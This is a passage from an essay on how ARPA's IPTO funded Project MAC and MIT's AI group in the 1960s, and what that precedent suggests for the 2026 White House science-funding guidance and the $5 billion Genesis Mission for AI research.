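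McCarthy had proposed time-sharing because AI programmers needed it, yet the AI group built its own system, ITS, instead of using the one Project MAC was building for everyone. Not all its members objected to the shared system, and Moses said he had been perfectly happy with CTSS. But once ITS worked, the group needed little from Project MAC except money and space.

Project MAC was soon arguing about money and space. Saltzer remembered that in the late 1960s Multics was "soaking up all of the money" and the AI researchers had trouble getting any. This is odd if they really were guaranteed a third of the funding, though the guarantee may not have covered extra money for Multics. In 1970 Minsky complained that another group had taken space his people needed. He also told Licklider that the project was too slow in passing on funds, and threatened to ask ARPA to separate the accounts. An independent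 AI laboratory could apply to ARPA for its own money.

The two sides also had different goals. Corbató's group wanted to show the computer industry that a large public service was possible, and it relied on professional programmers and formal approval of designs. Few graduate students worked on Multics, because it changed too fast to make a good thesis topic. Minsky's group wanted to understand intelligence, and its systems were only tools for that work. When the AI Laboratory became independent in 1970, Patrick Winston, then a graduate student there, hardly noticed any change.

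Norberg claims that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO's support and leadership, which is easier to defend for the support than for the leadership. At about $1 million a year, the MIT group alone would have used up two-thirds of the NSF computing office's 1967 budget for research nationwide. IPTO also backed AI at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Some of this research would surely have continued without ARPA, since McCarthy had begun work on Lisp, the MIT group's main programming language, in 1958. But it would have had far fewer people and machines.

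The evidence for leadership at MIT is weaker. ARPA's guarantee of a third of the money was important, because a director under pressure to finish Multics might well have spent it on that project. Apart from that, Minsky and Papert set the group's direction and left most of the choices about its computers to the hackers.

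## Project MAC and ARPA as a precedent for funding AI

People who cite ARPA's early computing program as a reason to fund AI research usually depend on three claims: that ARPA's money caused the results, that other agencies can copy its methods, and that AI today needs what computing needed in 1963. Even if ARPA deserved all the credit for interactive computing, a later government might fail to repeat its success, or might find that private companies were already paying for the work.

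### The policy lessons of 1999

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* argues from the history of computing that governments should pay for research whose results are too distant or too general for one company to profit from. IBM and AT&T both started small AI programs in the 1950s. When it became clear that basic research might produce nothing to sell for more than ten years, they cut the programs back or turned to more practical subjects, while ARPA continued to fund AI research.

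The council also favored building large, working systems such as SAGE, which watched for Soviet bombers. Missiles had become the greater threat by the time the Air Force installed it, but its engineers' work on magnetic memory and fast-responding computers spread quickly through the computer industry. The council wanted program managers to be free to change a project partway through, as IPTO's managers had been.

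The council cites Project MAC in its argument for having several funding agencies. NSF grants helped MIT show on a small scale that time-sharing worked, and ARPA then paid for a program too large for the NSF. The council therefore treats the project as evidence that agencies complement one another, not that ARPA's approach was the best. The handover was less clear-cut than the council suggests. The council credits the NSF-funded stage with connecting 24 terminals by 1964, a figure that matches the capacity of the machine ARPA paid for.

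The council gives a clearer example of the value of having several funding agencies. Michael Stonebraker, a Berkeley researcher, wanted to build a relational database, which stores data in linked tables. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned him down because the Defense Department was already supporting other database research. The NSF and two other military offices funded him, and his system helped establish what became a multibillion-dollar industry. If there had been only one funding agency, the first rejection might have ended the project.

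### What a study of successes can prove

The National Research Council acknowledges that it relies on "select examples" and that measuring the benefits of research is difficult, if not impossible, but it finds it "telling" that all nine of its main examples involved university researchers. Because the council chose the examples itself, this pattern is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Testing whether public money makes success more likely would also require looking at funded projects that failed and technologies that succeeded without public money. The council does mention one technology that succeeded mostly with private money, the personal computer, which Xerox and Apple developed.

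It also points out that failed projects can teach researchers something useful. This is true, but if successes and failures both count in favor of public funding, it is hard to say what would count against it.

A history of successes can still show that a method can work. Time-sharing was invented before ARPA began funding it, so ARPA cannot have caused the invention, though it probably caused much of the growth that followed.

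A stronger test would compare people who received money with similar people who did not. *Science*, a report Michael Kratsios (2026) wrote as President Trump's science adviser, cites such a study by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues. The study covered biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives long grants, asks for few reports and tolerates early failure. These researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal grants. IPTO's freedom and patience may have helped computer scientists in the same way, but a similar study of IPTO would be difficult because IPTO gave most of its money to a few places that were already among the strongest in the field.

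### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA later invested much more in AI itself. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion, on top of its usual computing budget, on its Strategic Computing program. The planners wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together, and then combine them in military systems. They promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles.

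The program never produced the machine intelligence it was meant to produce. Some of its parts succeeded, including a service that manufactured small batches of experimental chips for researchers, and the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors that grew out of work at MIT's AI Laboratory. But the parts were not integrated as planned. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose "expert system", a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, and did not get one.

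Strategic Computing was managed quite differently from IPTO's programs in the 1960s. Unlike Project MAC, it had a timeline of military applications from the start. Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, mainly wanted to strengthen the underlying technology, while Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, wanted applications he could sell to Congress. Contractors then had to prepare public demonstrations on schedule. Roland, who wrote the program's history with Philip Shiman, titles part of his chapter on the self-driving vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

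DARPA also had seven directors during Strategic Computing, one of them temporary, and reorganized its computing offices twice. Turnover alone is a weak explanation for the program's trouble, since IPTO did well with four directors in its first decade, but those four broadly agreed on their goals. Roland found that even veterans of Strategic Computing disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, although most thought it had made a historic contribution.

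It took eight months to settle the terms of his contract, and he concluded that DARPA stayed lean by having other institutions do its paperwork. One official worried that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies. DARPA's interest in how its history is told is a problem for anyone trying to learn from its record.

Strategic Computing disappointed people perhaps partly because DARPA had given up its methods of the 1960s, but it also started from a very different position than Project MAC. Licklider invested in time-sharing after a small group had shown it working. Nobody in 1983 had a working example of machine intelligence, and looser supervision probably would not have produced one by 1993.

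### ARPA's imitators

Several governments have tried to copy the method. Congress created ARPA-E for energy in 2007 and ARPA-H for health in 2022, and Britain opened its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023 with £800 million. All three give program managers much of the power that peer reviewers have elsewhere. ARPA-H and ARIA are too young to judge by the standard of Project MAC, whose effects took a decade or more to appear.

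In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (2020), Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy startups. The funded startups patented more than any comparison group. They did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but only about as well as the other clean-energy startups. So ARPA's method seems to transfer to energy at least in part, although 25 companies is a small sample.

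*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on immature technologies with a lot of room to improve, in fields that existing funders and companies do not serve well. Time-sharing in 1963 fits this description closely. Large AI models in 2026 fit it poorly because investors are already putting a lot of money into them, but less popular approaches to AI might still qualify.

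### Whether AI needs the money

Through Project MAC, ARPA paid for something computer manufacturers did not yet offer. AI today, by contrast, attracts ample private investment. Kratsios reports that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025.

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (June 2025) argues for public money anyway, mainly because federal support for basic research and widely available computing would complement industry spending. Kratsios partly agrees. He writes that academics do basic work on new algorithms that companies have less reason to pursue, and that this work will wither without access to very large computers. Such machines now cost billions of dollars, and the companies that own them can outbid any university for staff.

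Kratsios draws a different conclusion, however, about where most of the money should go. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, their guidance to federal agencies, Kratsios and Vought (2026) warn against "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". (Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending.) They want agencies to concentrate on using AI in other sciences and on work that industry is unlikely to do.

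Cole Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputes much of the reasoning behind this policy. He doubts that science is slowing down at all. If it is, he says, it has slowed while private sources already provide three of every four research dollars, so a larger role for business is an odd remedy. He adds that companies fund early research mainly where it serves their own plans. Few would have studied the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, before anyone knew it would lead to obesity drugs.

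This is a good argument for public science in general but a weaker one for public AI research, because Donovan cites AI and quantum computing as examples of early research that companies do fund.

The parallel with 1963 is strongest on access to machines. Few researchers at MIT could have afforded an IBM 7094, so Project MAC let them share one. A university researcher today can use a commercial AI model cheaply but cannot afford to train a comparable one. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to expand shared computing and to make it easy for students and small teams to apply. Project MAC's annual budget, however, was roughly $30 million in today's money, enough for a good-sized research team but not nearly enough for a leading AI company's computers.

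### The White House guidance of July 2026

The White House published Kratsios's report and the guidance on July 21, 2026. The report's first goal is to "prioritize the individual scientist over legacy institutions". Kratsios complains that federal agencies depend on a narrow set of established institutions, that their review panels favor safe ideas, and that researchers spend nearly half their federally funded time on paperwork. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) summarizes the proposal as giving money to researchers with big ideas rather than to elite universities.

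Kratsios and Vought want more awards to go directly to students and researchers, who could take the money with them when they change universities. IPTO instead preferred to fund teams at a few elite universities. Portable awards would give young scientists more independence, but would not have been enough to build Project MAC, because a researcher could not take a mainframe, its operators and several hundred users to another university.

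The second part of the guidance is much closer to IPTO's approach. Kratsios and Vought see a gap in projects that need teams of ten to a hundred people, and they recommend ARPA-style programs and the NSF's new X-Labs to fill it. The X-Labs will support independent research organizations with full-time staff and pay them as they reach agreed milestones. Kratsios thinks university laboratories are badly suited to big projects because students and junior researchers keep leaving.

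Project MAC partly supports him, since Multics depended on professional programmers, but the AI group relied heavily on students. The National Research Council reports that many industry managers consider educated students the most valuable product of university research. An organization that hires only professionals would lose much of that benefit.

The guidance on program managers could almost describe Licklider's office. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to recruit leading scientists for limited terms and give them "genuine discretion" over what to fund. They also want longer grants, ideally five years or more, with all the money set aside in the first year. But they insist on strict conflict-of-interest rules, which might have made it awkward for Licklider to fund his former university.

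The DARPA that Kratsios admires combines practices from different periods. He attributes its success to good program managers with real freedom, which was Licklider's approach. He also praises the questions that George Heilmeier, who tightened the agency's management in the 1970s, required people to answer about proposed programs. The two approaches can coexist, but Project MAC is evidence only for Licklider's.

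The National Research Council discusses Project MAC by name, but the White House does not mention it in making its case. Kratsios credits DARPA with the Internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, while he and Vought refer only to "certain Advanced Research Projects Agency programs", without naming the ARPANET either. Both sides are most interested in another precedent, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, which led to the NSF. A hostile review in Tech Policy Press, *OSTP Vision for Science is a Golden Age for Corporations*, teases Kratsios for trying to copy Bush's typeface. A friendlier review in City Journal also compares the two reports, and its author discloses that Kratsios used to sit on the board of the author's think tank.

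### The $5 billion for the Genesis Mission

The day after the report came out, Kratsios presented the largest single commitment connected with it, more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by linking AI models to the government's supercomputers, data and laboratories. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order that created it committed no money. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than fifteen agencies, including research awards, datasets and the use of facilities. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that companies and other partners have promised another $800 million, partly as computing credits and access to AI models.

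The government chose the first Genesis projects from open applications, whereas Licklider had approached researchers himself. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that 278 were chosen from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in eighteen. An open competition gives unknown researchers a better chance, but more than 4,700 teams wrote unsuccessful applications, which is the sort of burden Kratsios wants to reduce.

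It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is extra money for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that Kratsios told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. When committee members asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he did not know the details. They also cited an article in *Nature* alleging that about $1.5 billion of NSF money was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. According to UIDP, a group that promotes university-industry partnerships, he referred questions about the allocation to the NSF.

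If the allegation is right, the policy conflicts with the council's lesson about having several funders. Fifteen agencies contributing to one mission are less independent than fifteen that each decide what to fund. Stonebraker, for example, got funding for his database work because the NSF did not share DARPA's priorities.

The sharpest dispute is over who should choose the projects. The Office of Management and Budget has proposed a rule that, according to Kovac, would let political appointees rather than peer reviewers decide which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected. Kratsios defends the change, arguing that too few grants now go to groundbreaking ideas, and says NSF awards will still depend on merit.

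ARPA's IPTO funded research without outside peer review, but its managers were mostly researchers themselves, and Licklider knew enough about interactive computing to judge whether Fano's plan made sense. Its example may not support forgoing outside review when managers lack that expertise.
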